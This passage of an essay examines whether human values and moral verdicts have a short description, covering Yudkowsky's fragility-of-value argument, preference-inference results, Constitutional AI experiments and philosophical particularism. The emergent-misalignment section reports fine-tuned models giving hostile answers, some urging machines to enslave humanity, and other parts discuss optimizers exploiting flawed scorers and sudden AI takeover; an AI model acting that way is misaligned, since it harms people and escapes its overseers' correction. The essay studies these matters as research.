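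This fits the evidence on kin detection, where people respond to cues such as years of living together and not to relatedness itself. It is a strong argument against the idea that all human values reduce to reproductive success, but a weaker one about description length, because many drives can still follow from a short theory. The two kinship cues, for example, largely follow from Hamilton's theory. We also can't tell from the history how many drives there are or how many bits each one takes to describe.

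### Why facts might be different

Yudkowsky thinks that reasoning about facts, unlike value, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. Our ancestors had to find fruit trees, avoid poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them. Doing so gave them enough of this core for their descendants to discover general relativity. He doesn't expect values learned in some situations to extend to new ones in the same way. A machine that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth if the fourth involves a value that never came up in the others.

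The comparison is uneven because it sets a short method for finding facts against the values themselves. The facts that the method finds would fill libraries, and a method for finding out what people value could also be short. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that there is no simple "non-meta" solution, meaning a goal that the programmer writes out directly instead of a procedure for discovering one.

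One part of morality may also have a core of its own. Peña and colleagues found that a single principle, judging people by the strategy that everyone is supposed to follow, sustains cooperation in three classes of dilemma. But all three are games about whether to cooperate, and none involves beauty, truth or adventure.

### Many independent facts

Yudkowsky breaks his thesis into intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Intrinsic complexity means that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.

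He illustrates it with a programmer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and when corrected again, a person living in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

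The example is persuasive if the listener is a machine that knows nothing about people. Most adults, however, would need only the first correction, because someone who understood why the tiny programs are unacceptable would also reject the wired brain. So the dialogue shows only that the description is long for a listener without that background knowledge.

Yudkowsky compares the task to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he regards as impossible. Programmers have never written such a rule, but they have written fairly short programs that learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures. The resulting recogniser is long, and nearly all its length comes from the pictures.

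### The counting argument

Incompressibility is the claim that every attempt to reduce these many facts to an elegant principle will fail. Yudkowsky mentions two attempts that he thinks failed, Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. He expects such attempts to fail in general because hardly any 1,000-byte strings have a much shorter description.

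A byte is eight bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes. A description that saves at least ten bytes has at most 7,920 bits, and there are fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ descriptions that short. Each describes at most one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened by ten bytes is below

2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁷⁹

That is about one in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky's figure is "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is true but corresponds to a saving of about ten bits, not ten bytes.

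As the first section noted, such a count applies only to strings picked at random, and evolution and culture did not pick human values at random. A table of sunrise times for the next century also fills many thousands of bytes. By the same count, someone who didn't know where the table came from should be almost certain that it has no short description, but an astronomer can compute it from a few equations and some measurements.

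The counting argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that values consist of independent facts, because they will also doubt that values resemble a random string. Those who accept that the facts are independent don't need the argument, since independent facts by definition can't be derived from one another. The remaining evidence for incompressibility is the record of failed reductions and the history of separate drives. Both provide some support, but neither justifies odds anywhere near one in 2⁷⁹ that values can be compressed.

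### What a missing piece costs

Fragility concerns descriptions that are nearly right. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine working from 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might produce none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. *Complexity of value*, an older article on the wiki of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number. If you get only nine digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend.

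Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of minds that lack part of human values. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would produce those feelings without the discoveries, lovers or friends. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with genuine discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the last case is possible.

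Even if human values need a long description, it doesn't follow that small errors in the description would ruin them, because length and fragility are separate properties. A ten-digit phone number takes only 34 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph of a friend may take a million bytes, but she is still recognisable after thousands of them have changed.

How much value is lost when a future falls short on some values depends on how those values combine. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that an ideal future is fragile, partly by treating its value as a product of several factors. Suppose there are ten factors and a future achieves 90 per cent of each. Its total value is 90 per cent of the maximum if the factors are averaged, but about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) if they are multiplied. If one factor is missing and the rest are perfect, the average is still 90 per cent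 but the product is zero.

Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, since most people would see little point in a universe where nobody experiences anything. Adventure looks more like one item in a sum, because a future without it would be poorer but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky seems to accept some such difference. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would matter most, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just a few such things. This list is much shorter than Frankena's 18 items, but each value on it would take a lot of detail to describe. A full description of boredom, for example, would have to account for why people get bored with a repeated joke but not with breathing.

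Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions fragility more directly in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). She points out that in the usual examples, someone writes the description of human values by hand and forgets an entire value, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine that has learned from many pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils, and most of the faces it draws look like faces. Grace expects learned descriptions of human flourishing to have similarly mild errors.

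Her analogy is weaker for a machine that searches for the best possible outcome. A program that draws a typical face stays close to the pictures it learned from, but one that searches all possible images for the one its face detector scores highest may find a strange pattern that exploits a flaw in the detector. An error too small to matter in ordinary cases can determine which extreme case scores highest. So fragility depends partly on how hard the machine optimizes for the flawed description.

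How much harm the mistakes do also depends on whether anyone can correct them. Grace notes that the examples assume a machine that takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. Corporations and political systems already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, but laws and social pressure restrain them. If machines gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on how fast people corrected the errors compared with how fast the machines' influence grew, which nobody can determine from the description alone.

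### Three ways to a shorter description

Leaving out values that aren't moral would shorten the description. The LessWrong wiki concedes that someone could consistently hold that only some values are morally relevant and that these form a manageable set. Of Frankena's 18 entries, only a few, such as justice and good character, are moral in the narrow sense.

This reply works well for a morality made up of prohibitions, but less well for one that requires people to benefit each other. Outside a simulation, whether an act benefits somebody depends on what is good for them, which includes health, friendship, freedom and most of the rest of the list. By the chain rule from the first section, the rule and an account of what is good for people together have a long description, even if the rule itself is very short.

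Another way to describe human values is to give a program that would produce them. Yudkowsky considers a very simple program that repeatedly replays the evolution of life until it has produced a hundred billion intelligent species, then picks one that resembles humanity. If the program listed the species in order, 37 bits would be enough to identify the right one, since 2³⁷ is more than a hundred billion. The program and the 37 bits together might be far shorter than any list of values.

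The program is useless in practice because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and destroy billions of thinking beings along the way. But Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, not on its running time or the harm it causes, so if the program is possible even in principle, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values may be low. Yudkowsky deals with this by restricting his thesis to methods that are practical and acceptable. The restriction is sensible, but his claim then covers only descriptions that people could use, so it is weaker than the claim that values are incompressible.

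The most practical of the three ways is to give an indirect instruction. Yudkowsky himself has proposed a one-sentence instruction, that an advanced machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. A MIRI article quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) says that a formula for discovering human values is plausibly much shorter than the values themselves, but that as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed.

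### Telling values from mistakes

An indirect instruction has to specify how to work out what people want. Their behavior is the obvious evidence, but people make mistakes. If a man who says he wants to lose weight eats a third slice of cake, an observer has to decide whether he wanted the cake or gave in to temptation.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that the observer can't answer such questions by choosing the simplest explanation, even if he knows exactly what the man would do in every situation. Write π for this complete record of behaviour. An explanation of π has two parts. The reward function R gives a number for how much the man values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all his biases, oversights and weakness of will. An explanation fits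 if

p(R) = π

Three absurd explanations always fit:

- The man values nothing, and his planner produces π whatever the rewards are.
- He assigns 1 to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else, and he always picks the action with the highest reward.
- He assigns −1 to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else, and he always picks the action with the lowest reward.

In the second explanation he has never made a mistake, and in the third he has never done anything else. All three are short, because each consists of π and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, since applying its planner to its rewards produces π, and therefore

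K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

An observer who favours the shortest explanation thus has no reason to reject the absurd ones.

Even if the observer somehow finds the right explanation, simplicity won't help him tell the man's values from their exact opposite. The observer can put a minus sign in front of R and another inside the planner to cancel it. The new explanation reverses the man's values, yet it is barely longer and fits his behavior just as well.

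As with any measure of description length, someone could design the language so that a single symbol expresses the right explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by considering only languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without a proof, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones and contains information that π does not. It would have to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If Mindermann and Armstrong are right,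 the conditional complexity of a person's values is substantial even for an observer who can predict everything that person will do.

But the theorem is about choosing between explanations, and the information needed to choose may be small. One bit is enough to specify whether R or −R is correct, but no amount of observed behaviour supplies that bit. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to value and how rational they are. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The assumption that "people mostly do what they want, and mostly mean what they say about it" fits on one line, and it rules out all three absurd explanations and the reversed one. It doesn't settle the case of the third slice of cake, and nobody knows how many more lines a complete set of assumptions would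 need.

### What a learner of human language already has

Large language models, programs trained to predict text using a vast amount of human writing, learn many of these assumptions from passages in which people explain what they want, admit mistakes and criticise each other. Such a model may therefore need only a short instruction.

Barnett argued in 2023 that this had already happened to a considerable degree. To show how much a wish leaves unsaid, Yudkowsky had once described a man who wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building and gets his wish when an explosion throws her out of it. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would not make that mistake. It usually did what its users meant, and if someone described an outcome and asked whether it was good, its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers had overestimated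 how hard it would be to specify human values. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that a machine has to learn values, because nobody can write them out by hand.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answered that they had always expected an advanced machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. A historian can explain when a duellist would have felt insulted without wanting to fight a duel. Similarly, people who learn why selection favoured sex do not give up contraception. Barnett agrees that knowing and caring are different, but says that MIRI's researchers used to describe both as hard. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might predict moral judgements without caring about morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour extends naturally to new cases.

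Whether a model cares about human values matters a great deal for safety but much less for description length. If a model can give moral verdicts on request, a short question is enough to elicit them, whatever the model's own goals are. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that ordinary moral verdicts have low conditional complexity given a large body of human writing, but no evidence that they have a short description without it. It also does not show how reliable the verdicts would be in the strange and extreme cases that worry Yudkowsky, where ordinary people have no settled opinion for a model to learn.

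Part of this dispute is over the word "values". Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people make, whereas Yudkowsky often means what people would want if they knew and reflected much more. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on giving machines human values, most of which never define "values" and rely on "preferences" instead.

### One principle against twenty

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an experiment that compared short and long instructions directly. Kundu, Bai and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which trains its models partly on feedback from other models. One model writes two answers to a question, and another picks the better one according to a written principle. These choices train a preference model to score answers, and the scores then train the assistant that people use.

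Kundu and colleagues' long version had 20 principles, four against each of five kinds of statements that an assistant should avoid, such as those expressing a desire for power or for its own survival. The short version told the model to choose whatever was best for humanity, and they worded this instruction in several ways. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) adapts nine of these wordings, including "Avoid any harm to humanity" and an instruction to act as someone who deeply loves humanity would.

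The preference model trained on the general principle detected the five kinds of statement almost as well as the one trained on the 20 specific principles. It detected ordinary harmful content better than a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used the general-principle model to train an assistant, which people rated almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on principles that explicitly targeted harmful behaviour. The assistant was also less likely to express a desire for power. More specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

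Only the largest models learned to behave well from the general principle, as one would expect if the short instruction relied on knowledge that smaller models lacked. The largest had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most of that has nothing to do with morality, but a description that counted the five-word principle and not the model would omit nearly all of the information involved.

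The experiment is narrower than the question of human values. It measured which statements a model made or preferred, often in multiple-choice questions. Avoiding a few kinds of bad statement is much easier than describing a good future. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a very short instruction leaves important moral questions to a model whose workings nobody can inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour whichever views are most common there. Its developers may not find out which views those are until people are using it.

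### Narrow training with broad effects

Later experiments tested how closely a model's different kinds of good behaviour are connected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Yet about a fifth of the retrained model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile. Some recommended that machines enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

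The effect depended on the apparent motive. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model hostile. The model that became hostile seems to have learned something closer to "act like someone who harms people" than "write bad code".

Other researchers found that the change was small in a technical sense. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same broad effect in a smaller model by making about the simplest possible adjustment to a single layer of its network (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

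These results count against Yudkowsky's expectation that a machine trained in a few kinds of situation will learn little about how to behave in a new one. Security holes in code and the enslavement of humanity have little in common except that both are bad for people, yet the models treated them as related. So for a model that has already learned from human writing, the difference between behaving well and behaving badly has quite a short description.

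The connection presumably comes from the writing the model learned from, in which people who cheat their customers are often unpleasant in other ways. The experiments therefore don't show how long a description of good behaviour would be for a learner without that background. They also show only a rough division between good and bad, and a model could make that division and still misjudge how much freedom is worth giving up for security. And if a few thousand examples of bad code can disturb a model's behaviour in general, its grasp of human values is fragile in a way that Yudkowsky's essay didn't discuss, since the damage comes from further training and not from someone leaving out a value.

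### A constitution of 23,000 words

If only background knowledge mattered, instructions for models should have become shorter as the models improved. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution of about 23,000 words describing how its Claude models should think and behave. If English resembles the Russian prose that Kolmogorov studied, a text of that length carries roughly 15 to 25 kilobytes of information for a reader who knows the language and the subject, which is 15 to 25 times the length of the 1,000-byte string in Yudkowsky's example.

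The constitution contains only a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build biological weapons. Elsewhere, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, partly because it worries about how narrow rules generalise. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Betley and colleagues had observed similar generalisation in models trained to write insecure code.

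The length of the document is only an upper bound on the length of the instructions a model needs. Much of the text gives reasons, which a well-informed reader might have supplied, and some of it concerns the company's commercial arrangements. Anthropic has not shown that a document a tenth as long would have worked less well. Still, the company evidently didn't think one sentence about the good of humanity was enough, although its researchers had got surprisingly far with one in 2023.

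The text also leaves its most important words undefined. Anthropic says that by "good" and "ethical" it means whatever these words ordinarily mean. A philosopher who doubts that principles can replace moral judgement could approve of that choice, as could someone who thinks a short instruction is enough for a reader who already understands it.

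## Whether moral verdicts can be captured in principles at all

Philosophers have long debated whether principles can replace moral judgement. The debate is about codifiability, which is whether finitely many principles could entail every correct moral verdict. Generalists think that moral thought depends on principles. Particularists deny this, and many also deny that any finite list of principles would give the right answer in every case.

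### Theories that fit in a sentence

Some of the best-known moral theories are very short:

- Act utilitarianism: an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total happiness.
- Immanuel Kant's universal law: act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that you could will everyone to follow.
- T. M. Scanlon's contractualism: an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it.

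Each sentence relies heavily on a word or two that it doesn't define. Suppose a factory wants to release smoke over a village. To apply contractualism, someone has to decide whether the villagers could reasonably reject a principle that permits it, which means comparing their discomfort with other people's jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that "reasonable" is itself an evaluative word. Its definition may therefore contain part of the moral theory, as with "humiliate" in the first section. "Happiness" is probably easier to define without moral words, although a utilitarian still needs a way to compare one person's happiness with another's.

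A theory with a single principle avoids conflicts between principles. Two absolute principles, such as "never lie" and "always protect the innocent", conflict when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. The theory must then drop one of them, or at least add an exception.

### Ross's list of duties

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of seven duties that can conflict without any of them being false. They are to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute goods justly, benefit others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Ross called them prima facie duties. Each always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but another duty can outweigh it. An unjust act might be right, for example, if it saved Holland from flooding.

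Ross thought utilitarians were wrong to treat promises as merely a means to good results. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A utilitarian has to break the promise, but Ross thought such a small gain would not justify it.

His list has no rule for weighing the duties against each other. A fixed ranking would be short, since seven duties have only 5,040 possible orders and 13 bits are enough to pick one, but no ranking gives sensible verdicts. If keeping promises ranks above benefiting others, it is wrong to miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. If it ranks below, any benefit to others, however small, justifies breaking any promise.

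The missing rule for weighing Ross's seven duties could be short or extremely long. Suppose each duty can count for an act in ten degrees, against it in ten degrees, or not at all. Each duty then has 21 levels, so there are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible combinations. If people could reach the right verdict by giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, the rule would need only seven numbers. If the verdicts followed no pattern, it would need a separate entry for every combination. Ross left the weighing to judgement, and his list of duties is compatible with either possibility.

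### When a reason changes sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks that even Ross's list is too regular. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. Reasons for belief work this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

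Pleasure is a good test because few things seem to count more obviously in an act's favour. Imagine two torturers who cause the same amount of pain. One is sickened by the work and the other enjoys it. Most people would think the second torturer's acts are worse. On this view, his pleasure is another thing wrong with what he does, rather than a small benefit that the victim's pain outweighs. If pleasure always counted in an act's favour, his acts would instead be slightly less bad than the first torturer's.

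A generalist can answer by adding a condition, so that pleasure counts in favour unless it is pleasure at someone's suffering. But an audience that enjoys a film villain's downfall does nothing wrong, and many people would say the same of a woman who is glad to see her attacker convicted. The principle then becomes that pleasure counts in favour if it isn't pleasure at suffering, or if the suffering is fictional, or if the sufferer deserves it. This principle has three literals, counted the same way as for the reputation rules, which is one fewer than stern judging has.

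A principle that condemns pleasure in another's suffering unless the sufferer deserves it probably needs further qualification. Someone who attends executions for entertainment takes pleasure in suffering that may be deserved, and his pleasure still seems ugly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motive for particularism is that exceptions to moral principles are common and exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual. Applying the word "deserves" also requires a theory of punishment, which would make the principle longer if it were written out.

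Dancy has another objection to adding conditions. If I promised to meet you and nobody forced me to promise, then my promise is a reason to go. The absence of force enables the promise to be a reason, but isn't itself a reason to go. A principle that includes every such condition therefore describes what guarantees that the situation contains a reason, and Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. He may be right about what a reason is, but this doesn't affect description length, because a specification of the correct verdicts has to include the enabling conditions whether or not they are called reasons.

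Holism by itself doesn't make morality complex either. Under stern judging, whether helping earns a good or bad reputation depends on the recipient, yet the rule has only four literals. Generalists make the same point using Kant, who arguably thought that an act's contribution to someone's happiness counts in its favour only when that happiness is compatible with the moral law.

Particularists need the further claim that the changes themselves follow no finite rule. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) takes them to hold both that nobody can say in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason and that nobody can say in finite terms how the reasons in a situation combine into a verdict. He objects that the two claims together leave it unclear what a reason is. In the table of 1.8 billion combinations, saying that a promise "counts in favour" makes sense if a weightier promise tends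 to move the verdict towards keeping it. If the entries follow no pattern, a weightier promise could move the verdict either way, and the phrase has no obvious meaning.

### McDowell on kindness and arithmetic

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a virtuous person knows. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes somebody's right matters more, even though respecting it will upset someone else. A person who always gave way to feelings in such cases would act wrongly, so real kindness includes knowing when fairness matters more. The same goes for every other pair of virtues. McDowell infers that the virtues are a single complex sensitivity to what situations require. If so, we can't measure the description length of morality by describing each virtue separately and adding up the lengths.

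McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that one of them is unhappy are enough to explain what she does, but not why she acted on that concern rather than another, such as her wish not to disappoint the host. A ranking of concerns would explain it, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw one up in advance for every predicament. In his view, she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters. He also thinks that a virtuous person often doesn't weigh reasons at all. To a brave person who sees that they must stay, the danger is no reason to leave, although it would be in other circumstances. A formula that gave danger a fixed weight could not represent this.

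McDowell claims that however subtle a moral code is, there will inevitably be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to the person who wrote it, even if that person hasn't changed their mind. He offers little evidence for "inevitably" beyond saying that an unprejudiced reader should find the alternative implausible. He mostly argues against the assumption that people who judge consistently must be following a formula, whether or not they can state it.

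McDowell's argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's example, someone told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same thing. The numbers he wrote up to 1,000 couldn't have shown that he would do this, since they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". Telling him the formula doesn't help if he understands its words in his own way. McDowell concludes that people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic rests on this shared sense, then the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't show that moral judgements are arbitrary.

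This is a good defence of people who judge consistently without being able to state a principle. It isn't evidence that no principle exists, because "add 2" is an extremely short rule that predicts every number in the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Kantians would have little to worry about if their basic principle turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic. The fact that virtuous people seem simply to see what to do doesn't prove much either, because a fluent speaker can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks.

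The argument does bear on what a short description leaves unstated. The invariance theorem in the first section assumes a fixed machine that reads each program in only one way. A moral principle has human readers, and if McDowell is right, adding words to the principle can never fully replace what its readers share.

### The argument from learning

The most direct reply to particularism starts from the fact that people learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a chapter first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how learning more facts changes a verdict. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that he acted wrongly. When we learn that he had to break it to save a life, we decide that he acted rightly. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we again judge that he acted wrongly.

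People who think principles can capture moral verdicts and people who deny it both accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in descriptive facts, which can be stated without moral words. So in theory there is a complete table that pairs every fully described situation with its verdict. Neither side calls this table a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. They disagree about whether something shorter could replace it.

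Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right acts must share a pattern that descriptive words can express. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong, and later applies the words to new acts, mostly as other people do. If right acts shared no such pattern, the early examples would be no guide to the new cases, and people's agreement would have no explanation. So, they argue, anyone who has learned the words has picked up the pattern.

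The first section's tools show how much this proves. Take again the 20 yes-or-no features that give 1,048,576 kinds of act. Suppose a child learns the verdicts on 1,000 of them and then judges all the others correctly. Writing down one lesson takes 21 bits, 20 for the act and one for the verdict, so all the lessons take 21,000 bits. The child works like a program that turns the lessons into the full table, and therefore

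K(table | child) ≤ 21,000 + a small constant

A table with no pattern could take more than a million bits to describe. So if people learn morality from so few examples, their verdicts have a short description for anyone who already has a human mind.

The inequality doesn't show how much that mind contributes. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables, while the number of possible tables is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. The child must therefore have ruled out nearly all of them before the first lesson. The child might do this by preferring short rules, in which case the pattern is simple. Or the child might start with a great deal of specific information about what matters to people, in which case the pattern may be long and the lessons only fill in the gaps. The argument from learning is compatible with both possibilities.

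McDowell describes learning in much the same way. Teachers give a few instances, talk about them and say "and so on", and this works because pupils share a human nature and way of life. He adds that a hidden formula would make learning harder to understand, since the pupil would have to guess it from the same few instances. This argument is less convincing, because children learn grammatical rules that nobody has stated to them, and a learner with a strong preference for simple rules needn't guess wildly.

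Some particularists reply that the pattern exists only in moral terms. Cruel acts are all cruel, but a list of the physical and psychological facts about them would look like a jumble. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis, and Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to reject it. The thesis may well be true of any description that people would find illuminating. But a child recognises cruelty from what she sees and hears, so her brain must somehow get from such facts to the verdict. A full description of her brain would therefore contain the pattern, even if it looked shapeless when written out.

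Another reply is that people judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Dancy compares this with learning the word "and". The word joins two facts in "it rained and we went home", but not in "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker knows a range of uses and can understand a new one without deriving them all from a core meaning. Similarly, an experienced person knows a range of differences that cruelty or a promise can make. She can learn from an earlier case what might matter in the present one, but not what must matter. Benedict Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* notes that Dancy even allows principles a modest role, as reminders of the importance a feature can have.

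Someone could learn to judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones without extracting a principle, but what they learned could still be described by the remembered cases and a measure of how alike two cases are. If a person remembered 10,000 cases and each took 100 words to describe, the cases would fill a million words, or about ten long books. The measure of similarity could be harder to write down. A lie to a murderer and a lie to a customer may use the same words, and a measure that treats them as different has to take into account what is at stake for whom, so it would contain much of the moral content.

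Since brains are finite, the verdicts a person would reach must have a finite description. But a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording one bit for each would fill more than ten million long books. A description of the pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer could be far shorter than that and still be much too long for anyone to state or teach. In that case, they would be right that the pattern exists, but nobody would ever judge by reciting it, as particularists claim.

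Other positions fall in between. Richard Holton proposes that a principle contains an unspoken "and that's it", so that an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle overrides that one in the circumstances. On his view, each verdict has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all, so the total description would be endless even though each principle could be short. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat principles as true under normal conditions, which would exclude a bluffing game where deception is part of the fun. Some principles may have no exceptions. Even a committed particularist would struggle to describe a case where it is right to torture babies just for fun, so part of morality could be codifiable even if the rest is not.

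### A short principle that takes too long to apply

A principle that everyone could state might still be impossible to follow. Stenseke measures how hard a moral theory is to apply by the number of steps it takes to find out what the theory requires. In his main utilitarian example, the decision-maker has an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome, and only has to find the best plan.

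If the decision-maker can perform only one of n acts, he consults the oracle n times. The problem becomes difficult when he can combine acts, because their effects may interact. Suppose a council wants to maximise welfare and is considering a dam, a fishery and a clinic. On their own, they would add 6, 5 and 3 units of welfare. The dam would kill most of the fish, so building it with the fishery would take 9 units off their combined total. The clinic would add 2 more units if there were fishermen nearby to treat.

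| Plan | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Dam | 6 |
| Fishery | 5 |
| Clinic | 3 |
| Dam and fishery | 2 |
| Dam and clinic | 9 |
| Fishery and clinic | 10 |
| All three | 7 |

The best plan, worth 10, leaves out the best single project. Carrying out every project that is good on its own gives only 7. To be sure of finding the best plan, the council has to check all seven plans. With n projects there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, so 30 projects give more than a billion, which would take 34 years to check at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 projects would take 13 days and 90 would take 39 billion years. If the order of the projects also matters, ten projects already give almost ten million plans.

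Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Choosing the best plan of at most two acts is tractable, since 30 projects give only 465 such plans. Choosing the best plan of any size is intractable if the acts can interact in any way. Even if only pairs of projects interact, so that 465 numbers describe all the effects of 30 projects, nobody knows a method that finds the best plan quickly for every large set of projects. So a principle and the relevant facts can both have short descriptions even when there is no known way to reach the verdict quickly.

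Real councils often have an easier task. They may have only four or five serious options, and many projects hardly affect each other. They can also accept a plan that is good enough. For example, a council could start with the best single project, then keep adding the project that raises the total most, stopping when no addition would raise it. In the table, this method selects the dam and the clinic, for 9 units out of a possible 10. With 30 projects, it takes at most 465 checks. Stenseke warns that approximation raises the moral question of how far from the best is acceptable, and that some problems have no structure for an approximate method to exploit. Real councils also have no oracle, so they must predict the effects of their plans themselves.

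Rough rules can greatly reduce the work. Suppose the council has promised to carry out ten of its 30 projects, and another ten would seriously harm someone. If it keeps its promises and refuses to do serious harm, it has only ten projects left to decide on. That leaves 1,024 possible plans, including the one that adds none of the ten. Checking one plan a second would take 17 minutes instead of 34 years. The council may miss the best plan, but it will reach a decision. Alexander's rules of thumb save effort in the same way.

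Rules take little computation to follow only if it is easy to check whether they apply. Stenseke finds that rule-based theories also contain intractable problems, and some that no procedure could solve. A person who applied Kant's test strictly would have to work out what the world would be like if everyone followed that person's maxim, which may be no easier than predicting the consequences of a single act.

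Utilitarians have long distinguished the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should use when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with investing, where "buy low and sell high" defines success but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. If the exact standard is too hard to apply directly, people who accept it will still need promises, prohibitions and special duties to family. Their use of a dozen rules would therefore not show that the standard behind the rules was complex.

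But saving effort can't explain every rule on Ross's list. In his case of the 1,000 and 1,001 units, the calculation is already done, so a guide meant only to avoid calculation is no longer needed. Anyone who still thinks the promise should be kept must count promises as part of the standard itself, which makes the standard longer.

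## Whether a strategy in a simulation counts as morality

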